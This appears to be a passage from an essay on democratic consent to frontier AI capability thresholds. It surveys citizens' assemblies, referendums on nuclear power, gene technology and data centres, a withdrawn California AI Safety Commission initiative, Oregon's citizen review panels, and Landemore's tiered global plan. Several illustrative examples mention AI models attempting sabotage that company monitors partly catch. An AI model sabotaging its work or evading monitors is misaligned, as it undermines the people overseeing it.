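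South Korea's permanent Climate Citizens' Assembly, which began work in May 2026, may also take up AI. Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens’ assembly that is here to stay* explains that members are chosen by lot and have a say in what they discuss. The Climate Assembly Wiki, an archive by one of the assembly's moderators, lists data centres' electricity demand as a proposed topic in *AI and Data Centers*. Lee (2026), in *South Korea to establish 'Climate Citizens' Assembly' under national climate body*, reported that the climate ministry had proposed giving government agencies three months to say whether they would adopt the assembly's recommendations. Agencies could still refuse, but they would have to do so openly and promptly, an assurance the French members did not have.

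Ireland held a citizens' assembly on abortion before its 2018 referendum, and a parliamentary committee now wants a national one on AI. The committee first recommended it in December 2025 as one of 85 proposals, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). It repeated the recommendation in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, then urged the government to set up the assembly. Fine Gael, his party, is in government, but ministers do not have to act on a committee's recommendation. Geoghegan spoke mainly about jobs, education, healthcare and online safety, so the assembly may not cover capability thresholds even if it goes ahead.

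Some events called assemblies don't choose participants by lottery. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Such participants know a lot about how organisations use AI, but many belong to organisations with an interest in the outcome, and as a group they do not mirror the population. The university distinguished the event from a citizens' assembly, which it defined as a randomly selected group, and one of the event's main recommendations was that the UK should have a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

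Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, would give an assembly the much bigger job of setting the pace of frontier AI. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. By this analogy, companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a race if they trusted one another to keep to it. Outside evaluators can check what a company is doing, but if companies hire the evaluators and write the thresholds themselves, a rival has little reason to believe the result. Landemore and Tang want a body that all sides find credible, so they propose an assembly drawn from the whole world. This would work only if companies and countries do prefer a shared slowdown, and a company that expects to win the race and survive winning it may not.

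### How much consent an assembly can give

The main strength of assemblies is that their members come to understand the question. Members of the French convention spent seven weekends with scientists, officials and lobbyists, compared with the few seconds a person spends answering an opinion poll. Members can ask again when they don't understand an answer, and they have to work out what a recommendation would do before they can write it. This process would suit the narrow question about Company C and its model.

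Disclosure depends on who controls the witness list, and an assembly usually can't compel a company to give evidence. Voluntariness depends on whether members can reject the whole proposal. The French convention could refuse any particular measure, but it had no mandate to reject the target. If organisers asked an assembly only what safeguards a developer should have before crossing a threshold, members who wanted no crossing at all would be in a similar position, so the ballot would have to include the option of refusing the crossing.

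Citizens' assemblies are weakest on authorisation. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between representatives whom people have authorised to act for them and representatives who resemble them. A good lottery selects members who resemble the public, but the public hasn't authorised them and can't vote them out afterwards. Kalayci and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they see its members as people like themselves. Accepting a decision afterwards falls short of authorising it, though it would help a government enforce the decision.

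Juries, which defenders of assemblies can cite, are only a partial precedent for letting an assembly decide how much risk of catastrophe a country should run. Jurors can send people to prison although neither the defendant nor the public chose them. But they apply an elected parliament's law to one case, and a judge can correct some of their mistakes on appeal. The assembly would make the rule itself, and nobody could appeal after a catastrophe. Governments rarely give assemblies such power. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that the vast majority have informed policy made by others.

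Since holding back needs less authorisation than going ahead, an assembly's "no" could carry more weight than its "yes". If 100 ordinary people spent several weekends studying the evidence and two-thirds then opposed crossing a threshold, a government would have a strong reason to stop the developer, even though the public had not authorised those people to speak for it. If two-thirds were in favour, the government would know that informed people can accept the risk, but it would not yet have the consent of the millions who had not been asked.

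## Referendums on risky technology

A referendum gives a vote to the millions of people an assembly leaves out. Everyone on the electoral roll gets the same question and can answer no, including people who would never spend a weekend listening to experts debate. But nobody has to study before voting, and voters can't reword the question or add a condition.

### Who asks, and what counts as an answer

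Countries differ on who can call a vote. Austria's parliament can submit one of its own laws to voters before the law takes effect. In Italy, 500,000 voters can force a referendum on repealing all or part of an existing law, or on a constitutional amendment that parliament passed by less than two-thirds. They can't put a new law to the vote. Swiss campaigners who collect 100,000 signatures can put a new article of the constitution to the vote, and Californians can propose ordinary laws by petition. A measure that citizens propose is called an initiative. Whoever starts the process normally writes the measure, although California's attorney general writes the petition's title and summary.

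A simple majority is usually enough to pass a measure, but changes to the Swiss constitution also need a majority in most of the cantons, the country's regions. In 2020 an initiative on how Swiss companies behave abroad won 50.7% of the national vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

A turnout rule can let the minority win a referendum. An Italian referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of the electorate votes. Suppose 40% of the electorate want to repeal a law, 25% want to keep it and the rest don't care enough to vote. If both sides vote, turnout is 65% and repeal wins with about 62% of the vote. If the law's supporters stay at home, turnout is 40% and the law survives. Denmark avoids this problem for constitutional amendments by requiring yes votes from 40% of the electorate, so opponents gain nothing by staying at home instead of voting no.

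A government may disregard the result of an advisory referendum, but a binding result has legal force. In Sweden's advisory referendum of 1955, 83% of voters rejected a switch to driving on the right. Parliament approved the switch eight years later, and it took effect in 1967.

### Votes on nuclear power and gene technology

In November 1978, Austrians voted on a law that would have allowed the country's first nuclear power plant, already finished at Zwentendorf on the Danube, to start operating. About 50.5% voted no on a turnout of 64%, and the plant never opened. The margin was fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so the result would have been reversed if 15,000 people had switched from no to yes. Parliament banned nuclear power generation the following month.

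Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who supported nuclear power apparently voted no to get rid of him. He stayed in office and won a larger majority at the general election six months later, so many Austrians must have rejected the reactor but still wanted him as chancellor.

Austria could safely reject its nuclear reactor after building it because a reactor that has never run, unlike a finished AI model, is fairly harmless and nobody can steal a copy of it.

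Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The political parties drew up three options, none of which would have kept nuclear power permanently. Options 1 and 2 both allowed Sweden to finish and run 12 reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity permitted. Option 2 added energy saving and public ownership of major power plants. Option 3 would have stopped expansion and closed the six working reactors within ten years. Option 2 got 39.1% of the vote, option 3 got 38.7% and option 1 got 18.9%.

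Parliament read the result as a mandate to close every reactor by 2010, a date that had not been on the ballot. In 2010, ten of the twelve were still running, and parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. By then the advisory vote had guided policy for thirty years, and many of the people living with it had been too young to take part.

Italians have voted against nuclear power twice. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, they faced three questions on the subject:

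- whether to repeal the government's power to choose sites for nuclear plants when local authorities would not
- whether to repeal payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants
- whether to repeal the state electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad

Between 72% and 81% voted for repeal on each of the three questions. None of them was about whether Italy should close its reactors, but politicians treated the result as a vote to close them, and by 1990 the country had shut them all.

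Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed laws to bring nuclear power back. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters chose to repeal them. That figure exaggerates the agreement, because many supporters of nuclear power stayed at home, hoping turnout would fall short of the quorum. Turnout reached 55%, so roughly half of the electorate still voted for repeal.

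In 1998, 67% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified animals and plants. Researchers had marched against it, warning that it would cripple medical research. In 2005, campaigners proposed a much narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops that left laboratory research alone. Voters approved it with 55.7% in favor and a majority in every canton.

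The moratorium seems a good model for a capability threshold, since it was narrow, had an end date and left time for research. The Swiss government used the pause to fund a research programme on modified plants. In 2012 the researchers reported finding no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has kept extending it. The 2005 voters had agreed to five years, and nobody has asked them since whether they want more. If a public approved a six-month permission for a developer, politicians could likewise keep renewing it without another vote.

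### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally for the elections site Ballotpedia, covers 41 of these measures. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five outright bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Trackers disagree about which measures to include. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Alex Lundry (2026) counted 47 contests, of which restrictions won 46, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes.

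Lundry also worked out how large a share the restricting side won on average for different kinds of question:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether they wanted data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a set size or power use | 14 | 71% |
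| A rule about procedure | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires the largest data centres to give financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. It won more than 87% of the vote, according to Van Wert Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data centre they can picture but divide over procedural rules. If that holds, the public is less likely to vote for a careful approval process for AI. In Grove City, Ohio, for instance, 55% backed a rule that developers must win a public vote before building anything that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. These limits work much like AI capability thresholds. However, the evidence on procedure is thin because there were only five such measures, in different towns. Average support rises to 57% without Harwood, North Dakota, where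 most of the roughly 430 voters rejected a requirement for independent reviews and public hearings.

People objected more to the data centres themselves than to what AI might become. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai that Lundry cites, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% named harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in the result, but other evidence supports its findings. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in northern Florida said that people he canvassed nearly always raised utility bills and data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* also attributes the resistance to local nuisances rather than dislike of AI.

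A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters gives the clearest sign that opposition to data centres is local. Respondents split 40% to 40% on data centres across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Someone who feared what a new model could do would have no reason to object less if a company trained it two states away. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans were opposed, but national polls like this one, which ask only about people's own areas, can't separate opposition to a nearby data centre from fear of what the models could do.

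The measures could not have limited AI capability anyway, because a company refused a site in one town can build elsewhere and train the same model. The votes do show that people will turn down a technology project when they get the chance, even if their elected officials support it. In February, the council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved the rezoning of 546 acres. Residents gathered signatures to overturn the decision, and about 80% of voters rejected the rezoning.

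Some people probably did vote against AI itself. Lundry suggests that data centres lost so heavily because they were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could vote down. By the same reasoning, opponents of AI may have voted against data centres because they had no other way to vote against AI. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though the question combined the two. Answers also depend on how pollsters ask. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes.

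### California's AI Safety Commission initiative

Californians might have voted the same day on a measure about AI capability itself. On 1 December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident with no campaigning experience, filed initiative 25-0034. The 28-page amended version, *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), would have created a seven-member state AI Safety Commission. The governor would have appointed three members, the attorney general two and the leaders of the legislature the other two. All seven would have needed relevant expertise, so the commission would have had no lay members.

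The commission would have defined a "Frontier Capability Threshold", the level of ability at which AI poses a material risk to jobs, safety, human control, democracy or the distribution of power. Until it did, a system would have crossed the threshold if it met any one of three tests:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations
- it passed the licensing exams of at least three professions, such as law and medicine
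- it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help

Companies above the threshold would have had to file a plan for preventing or making up for these harms, and the commission would have certified those whose plans matched the industry's best practice. Certified companies would have had to give 14 days' notice before expanding their AI's capabilities. Uncertified companies would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed their expansions for up to 180 days. If the commission had missed its deadlines, the company could have gone ahead.

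These delay orders were much weaker than they appear. The commission could delay a company only if its plan was inadequate, the gap created a material risk, a certified rival had shown that something better was feasible, and the delay was needed to stop the company from getting ahead of that rival. It could never delay the whole industry. Suppose Company A's monitors catch 95% of its models' attempts at sabotage and Company B's catch 80%. The commission could delay B until it improved. If both companies caught only 50%, the commission could not delay either, although the public would be in far more danger.

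The commission had stronger powers in an emergency. It could stop a company for 14 days if there was substantial evidence of a "clear and present danger" of catastrophe or an imminent loss of human control, and after a hearing it could extend the order for up to 60. It could also have required advance approval for a category of high-risk expansions, but the draft does not explain how that would fit with the protection against delaying everyone. Violating an order could cost a company 20% of its Californian revenue, and executives who deliberately defied an emergency order could go to prison if doing so created a substantial risk of catastrophe.

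Few voters would have learned about these limits from the official summary. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), the summary stated that the commission could "limit expansion of AI system capabilities if company's safety plan is inadequate". This is true, but it leaves out the comparison with a rival, the 180-day limit and the ban on delaying everyone. CalMatters (2026) described what seems to be the same measure as letting a commission slow or stop AI development if its members suspected catastrophic risk, although the draft would have required more than suspicion.

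The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, wrote in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission could delay expansions "in limited circumstances". It expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties on the companies would generally cover. It also noted that companies might change their research or investment in California in response, and that the effect on tax revenue was uncertain.

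If the measure had passed, Californians would have given seven appointed experts the power to set the threshold and update it at least once a year. Voters would not have known where the threshold would end up, and they would not have consented to any particular AI system. The legislature could not have weakened the arrangement without another public vote, a protection that frontier developers' own policies lack.

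The initiative never came close to the ballot. Oldham could start collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 and needed 546,651 valid ones. State officials advised campaigns to submit them by 17 April to have a good chance of making the November ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. That left 72 days, or about 7,600 signatures a day. Campaigns usually hire people to collect signatures, which would have cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature (Ballotpedia, 2025). Oldham told Politico that he had never intended a serious campaign and only wanted people to see the idea. He had written the draft himself, with chatbots helping on the legal details.

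Oldham withdrew the initiative before the end of February and blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which draws on the Politico interview. OpenAI had found out that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and had asked California's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections. Oldham called the link a coincidence. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measure and opposed it. The initiative would almost certainly have failed without money, whether or not OpenAI pressured him. Two initiatives on AI and child safety stayed in circulation but fell short of the signatures they needed, as the state's notices *Failure of 2002* and *Failure of 2013* record (Hackeling, July 2026, and Hackeling, August 2026).

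### What voters know, and what they do without knowing it

Hardly anyone would have read Oldham's 28 pages before voting. In *Demanding Choices* (1998), a study of ballot measures in the American states, Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan argue that voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no. Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 constitutional changes their governments have put to them, and in 2023 opponents of the latest one campaigned on the slogan "If you don't know, vote no".

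This would favour whoever worded the question so that a no vote suited them. Unsure voters would tend to hold developers back if the ballot asked for permission to cross a capability threshold, and to let them through if it asked for a ban on crossing. But the effect is clearly not overwhelming. In the data centre votes, people said yes to restrictions about as readily as they said no to permissions, and Italians voted yes to repeal their nuclear laws. In all these cases voters chose the option that kept new nuclear plants and data centres out of their surroundings, whether or not it changed the law. Perhaps unsure people care more about keeping things as they are than about voting no. If so, a public vote on AI would favour caution under either wording, at least until people came to think of rapid progress as normal.

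Voters may also ignore the question and judge the government that asked it. Mark Franklin, Cees van der Eijk and Michael Marsh argued in *Referendum Outcomes and Trust in Government* (1995) that this had happened in European votes on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Palle Svensson's 2002 study of five Danish referendums on Europe found that Danes had mostly voted according to their views on Europe. Sara Hobolt's *Europe in Question* (2009) helps to reconcile these findings. She found that people rely more on their views of the issue when a campaign is intense and gives them plenty of information. A vote on a capability threshold would probably get an intense campaign, but the result would be harder to interpret if a president tied his own future to it, as Kreisky nearly did.

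The best evidence that uninformed voters can still vote sensibly comes from California's November 1988 ballot, which included five competing measures on insurance reform, most of them long and technical. Arthur Lupia surveyed a few hundred people leaving polling stations in Los Angeles County and published the results in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). He tested what they knew about the measures and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. People who knew little about the content but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed people. Those who knew neither voted quite differently. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could reason that a measure insurers supported would probably not provide it.

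Lupia showed that the two groups voted alike, but that is a lower standard than understanding the risk. A patient who agrees to an operation only because a trusted friend recommends it may be making a good decision, but has not given informed consent. Shortcuts also help some people more than others. In mock election campaigns that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran for a 2001 study, shortcuts helped politically expert participants choose the candidate who best matched their own views, but often misled those who knew little about politics.

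Voters can use an endorsement as a shortcut only if they know what the endorser wants. Insurers in 1988 plainly wanted to protect their profits, but AI companies' motives are harder to read. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for limits on AI, but Anthropic opposed Oldham's. A company might support a threshold because it fears its own models or because the rule would slow its rivals. Oldham's delay orders, for example, would have shielded certified companies from competitors with weaker plans. Voters could therefore be wrong to assume that anything the industry opposes is good for them, or to trust a company because it sounds worried. They would do better with an endorser that had studied the question and had nothing to gain from the answer, and an assembly that met before the vote could fill that role.

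## Combining a deliberating group with a popular vote

A small group could study a capability threshold before the whole electorate votes on whether to consent to crossing it. The group's understanding can guide voters only if they hear about the group and have some reason to trust it. Ireland, British Columbia and Oregon have all combined a deliberating group with a popular vote on other issues, and each divided the work between the group and the voters differently.

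### Who writes the question

In Ireland, a small group of citizens made recommendations on abortion, and politicians turned them into a referendum question. The constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983, and only a referendum could change it. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 ordinary people, chaired by a judge. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. In April 2017, 87% of members voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be legal without restriction as to reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the same issues and settled on a limit of 12 weeks. The government drafted the amendment and published an outline of the law it would pass if the amendment succeeded. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the amendment.

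Irish voters decided only whether parliament could regulate abortion. The 12-week limit was in the draft law, which a later parliament could change. Voters therefore authorised parliament to decide, with good evidence of what it would do first. A similar vote on AI would let parliament license the crossing of capability thresholds. Voters would be giving less specific consent than if they approved one company's use of one model.

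In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, so the two similar percentages are not good evidence that the assembly persuaded the country. The assembly probably did more to convince politicians that the public was ready.

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites Ireland's votes on abortion and same-sex marriage as successes for this method. Irish voters have also rejected proposals that came from deliberating groups. On the day in 2015 when they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against letting people stand for president at 21, though the same convention had proposed both changes. In March 2024, 74% rejected an amendment on care that had begun in another assembly. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures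 to support care, but the government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support it. Some disability campaigners opposed the amendment because it was so weak.

British Columbia kept politicians away from the proposal by giving the job to 160 randomly selected citizens. This Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform had a year to decide whether the province needed a new electoral system and, if so, to put a proposal to a referendum (Lang 2007). Its members backed the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, by 146 to 7. The referendum question, printed in the assembly's final report, asked voters whether to adopt the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", so even people who knew nothing else would learn who had proposed it.

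In May 2005 a new voting system proposed by British Columbia's citizens' assembly won 57.69% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, according to Campbell (2024). It failed because the government required 60%. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters during that campaign and found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some trusted the members because they had become experts, and others because they were ordinary people. By the time the province voted on the same system again in 2009, the assembly had dissolved and could not answer its critics. About six in ten voters rejected the system. The Tyee (2009) reported that opponents thought people had become better informed, while supporters blamed misinformation.

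About 95% of the members who voted had supported the change, far more than the public did. The gap was wider in Ontario, where the assembly recommended a new electoral system by 94 to 8 in 2007 and only 37% of voters agreed. A near-unanimous assembly vote to let a developer cross a threshold would therefore be poor evidence that the public would allow it.

### Oregon's one-page statement

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel has no say over the question. It studies a measure that someone else wrote and then explains it to voters. Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020) describes a commission of 11 people, including former panellists and moderators, that chooses which measures to review. Each panel has 18 to 24 voters who reflect the electorate. They receive roughly the average daily wage, according to Puthenpurayil's *What is the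 Citizens Initiative Review Commission?*

The 2014 panels met for four days. Members learned about the measure on the first day and questioned advocates and experts on the next two. On the last day they ranked their findings and wrote the strongest arguments for and against. The state prints the resulting page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

Panellists can filter out weak claims. When the first panel reviewed Measure 73, a 2010 proposal for longer prison sentences, supporters told it that every dollar spent on prison saved four. The panellists who favoured the measure left this out of their argument because they couldn't verify it and had seen another estimate that put the saving at $1.03. Panellists can also point out what a measure leaves open. In a statement on medical marijuana, which the Citizens’ Initiative Review (2021) reprints, panellists opposed to the measure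 warned that supporters were saying "trust us" before anyone had written the rules. The same warning would also have applied to California's AI Safety Commission initiative, which left the commission to define the threshold after the vote.

But a panel can't fix a bad ballot question. Measure 73 combined longer sentences for repeat sex offenders with jail for repeat drunk drivers. According to *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021), most of the panel wanted to tell voters that these were separate issues, but the organisers said the law did not allow it in the section where the panel wanted to put it. A panel reviewing an AI measure that bundled training, internal use and public release would need the right to tell voters that these are separate issues.

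Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, list seven early reviews in which the panel took a vote:

| Measure | Panel | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences, Oregon 2010 | 21–3 against | 57% for |
| Medical marijuana supply, Oregon 2010 | 13–11 for | 56% against |
| Surplus corporate tax for schools, Oregon 2012 | 19–5 for | 60% for |
| Private casinos, Oregon 2012 | 17–7 against | 71% against |
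| Top-two primary elections, Oregon 2014 | 14–5 against | 68% against |
| Labels on modified food, Oregon 2014 | 11–9 against | 51% against |
| Labels on modified food, Colorado 2014 | 11–9 for | 66% against |

Voters sided with the panel four times out of seven, about what coin tosses would produce. The two panels on food labels considered much the same issue in the same year and reached opposite conclusions, each by 11 to 9. Either panel would have tied if one member had changed sides, so a close panel vote should carry little weight in a decision about catastrophic risk.

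### Whether voters hear, learn and follow

Roughly half of Oregon's voters never hear of the review. In phone surveys, the share who had heard of it by the time they voted rose from about 40% in 2010 to 54% in 2014. In 2014, 36% of voters read a statement according to the researchers' 2015 report, or 44% according to their slides for the legislature, *The Citizens’ Initiative Review*. The true figure may be lower than either, because only 3% of the people pollsters tried to reach took part in the 2014 survey, and people who answer political surveys probably pay more attention to politics than those who don't.

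People who read a panel's statement learn from it. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states. Researchers randomly decided what 10,872 voters would read before a true-or-false test on the measure. People got 44% of the answers right without the statement and between 54% and 60% with it, depending on the estimate. People who read only the panel's statement got 50% right, compared with 44% for those who read only the state's official guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, which is encouraging because AI could become a divisive subject.

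These gains look smaller across a whole electorate. If 40% of voters read the statement and their scores rise by 10 to 16 points, the average voter's score rises by only 4 to 6 points. Even that assumes people at home read as carefully as people in an experiment.

The statement on Measure 73 seems to have changed votes. In the last weeks of that campaign, Gastil and Knobloch randomly divided 431 people who had neither voted nor opened the pamphlet into four groups. One group read nothing, one the state's covering letter, one the official summary and one the panel's statement. Among those who had chosen a side, 40% of the people who read the statement supported the measure, compared with about two-thirds in each of the other groups.

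The statement also made readers less sure of themselves. Only 45% were ready to say yes or no, against 74% of those who read the official summary. Two-thirds of the summary's readers thought they knew enough to vote well, compared with fewer than half in the other groups. A good briefing on a capability threshold might also leave voters less certain, which would be reasonable because nobody can measure the risk.

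The researchers roughly estimate that 66% of people who had never heard of the review voted for Measure 73, compared with 35% of those who read the statement thoroughly. The thorough readers made up a fifth of the electorate. If everyone had read the statement as thoroughly and reacted the same way, the measure would have failed by nearly two to one.

The best evidence that a statement changed votes comes from the review of Measure 73, but that was the only one of the 13 reviews for which the pooled study found no gain in knowledge. The earlier phone survey, however, had found that readers of the statement were better informed on four points. John Gastil has also led most of this research, and he had proposed citizen review panels himself in a 2000 book, as he explains in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*.

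Most readers didn't simply copy the panel's vote. Just before the 2010 election, more than half of those who had read a statement did not know how the panel had voted, and most who tried to remember got it wrong. In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, Gastil (2014) argues that readers use the information to decide for themselves. That is closer to informed consent than following an endorsement, which is what the voters in Lupia's insurance study did.

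Oregon's legislature never gave the review public money. To keep it independent, the commission can't accept donations from political committees or from company or union treasuries, so its money has to come from foundations and individuals. A lack of funds kept it from running a statewide review in 2018 or 2020. In 2026 it had nothing to review because, for the first time in 60 years, no initiative qualified for Oregon's ballot (News From The States (2026)). A government that wanted a panel before every vote on AI would have to fund the panels itself.

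### When people dislike the answer

Sean Ingham and Ines Levin reported in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Influence Public Opinion?* (2018) that people who learned a mini-public's conclusions moved towards them. But it is harder to get those who remain unpersuaded to accept the result. In survey experiments for *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022), Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien compared decisions that involved citizens with decisions that politicians made alone. People who disliked the outcome thought the process fairer when citizens had taken part, though they were still less satisfied than people who got what they wanted.

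Consulting a mini-public and then ignoring its recommendations may be worse than not consulting one at all. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this on 3,102 Belgians in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023). Compared with when politicians decided without a mini-public, support for the political system was higher when the government adopted a mini-public's recommendations and lower when it rejected them. A referendum could also overrule an assembly, as British Columbia's did, though people may resent this less because they took part in the decision themselves. In a Swedish experiment with school classes, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2012) found that students considered a decision most legitimate when they had voted on it directly.

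All these experiments involved ordinary policies or low stakes. A parent who thinks a new model might kill their children has much more reason to reject a fair decision than someone who dislikes a tax.

### Deliberation before California's ballot

California has long ballots and no official review like Oregon's, although 77% of likely voters in a 2022 survey supported an independent citizens' commission to study initiatives. Healthy Democracy, the nonprofit that runs Oregon's panels, tried an unofficial one there in 2018. In 2024 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab planned an online deliberative poll. Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate* explains that hundreds of Californians would spend about a day and a half discussing measures by video in groups of ten. Software would moderate, limiting each speaker to 45 seconds at a time. The lab would then publish how participants'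 opinions had changed, so other voters could take this into account.

The most likely subject was a set of three competing amendments on taxes. In June 2024 the state's Supreme Court removed the business-backed one from the ballot, and the lab does not appear to have published results for any of them. The lab did use the platform for another exercise, in which 719 Californians considered 56 ideas for the state's long-term future (California 100). Some opinions hardly changed, such as support for banning home sales to foreign buyers who would not live in the homes, which went from 67.1% to 67.3%. None of the ideas was on a ballot, so the exercise can't show whether other voters would have noticed it.

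### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's August 2026 plan would apply the combination to the whole world, starting with the AI companies' products. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. In the first tier, chatbots would ask these users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a short draft constitution for AI and show where regions disagree. This tier would allow the plan to reach many people quickly. Landemore points out that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025.

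People who answer a chatbot never hear one another, so in the second tier they would meet online in real time, with AI moderators, to test the draft and replace parts of it. Landemore models this on Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. The third tier would add local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and end in a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Governments would supply money, official standing and a commitment to act. In 2023 Landemore, Sorota and Tang expected the United Nations to start the process. Landemore now wants company chiefs to start it, because they can move faster, and the UN to convene the final assembly.

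She concedes that a document from the first tier would have "limited legitimacy", because chatbot users may not represent humanity. The models that summarise their answers are also biased, and a few companies control these models. Even the final constitution would not be legally binding. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would gain force only as governments and campaigners invoked it over decades.

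She defends the first draft by arguing that early democratic constitutions also excluded people, especially women, and that later generations corrected them. This argument works for a statement of principles that people can revise, but not for permission to take an irreversible step.

### Using the tiers for one threshold

Landemore's plan addresses what AI is for, a much broader question than whether Company C may use Model M for six months. The tiers could still help with the narrower question if organisers used each for a different purpose. They could use the chatbot consultation to find out what people want to know and which conditions they would attach, without counting the answers as votes. Company C should not run the consultation, because it would be asking its customers about its own product.

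The second tier could test the wording. Organisers could tell half of a random sample that the monitors miss 1 in 100 attempts at sabotage and the other half that they catch 99 in 100, and have both halves discuss the question. If the two versions produced different answers, the question would not be ready for a ballot. An assembly of about 100 people would then settle the text and write a page in the Oregon style, including the arguments of members who disagreed. If two-thirds of them opposed the crossing, the government could refuse it without a popular vote, since refusal needs less authorisation. Otherwise the question would go to the voters, and a yes would require a supermajority. Since so many Oregonians missed the page in their pamphlet, the organisers should print the assembly's main findings and its vote on the ballot paper.

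Time is the main obstacle. Ireland took about 19 months from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum, and British Columbia took 16. At that pace, Company C would wait more than twice as long for an answer as the six months its permission would last. A country could shorten the wait by holding one referendum on the general terms, such as how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards a developer needs, and leaving a standing assembly to apply them to each model. This would take away voters' say over individual models, much as the Irish left the details of abortion law to parliament. Voters would need a way to take that power back before the assembly approved something they could not undo.

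## How stable public opinion is, before and after deliberation

Voting once on general terms and letting an assembly apply them for years makes sense only if voters' opinions stay roughly the same. The political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on whether they do in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. He estimated that 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

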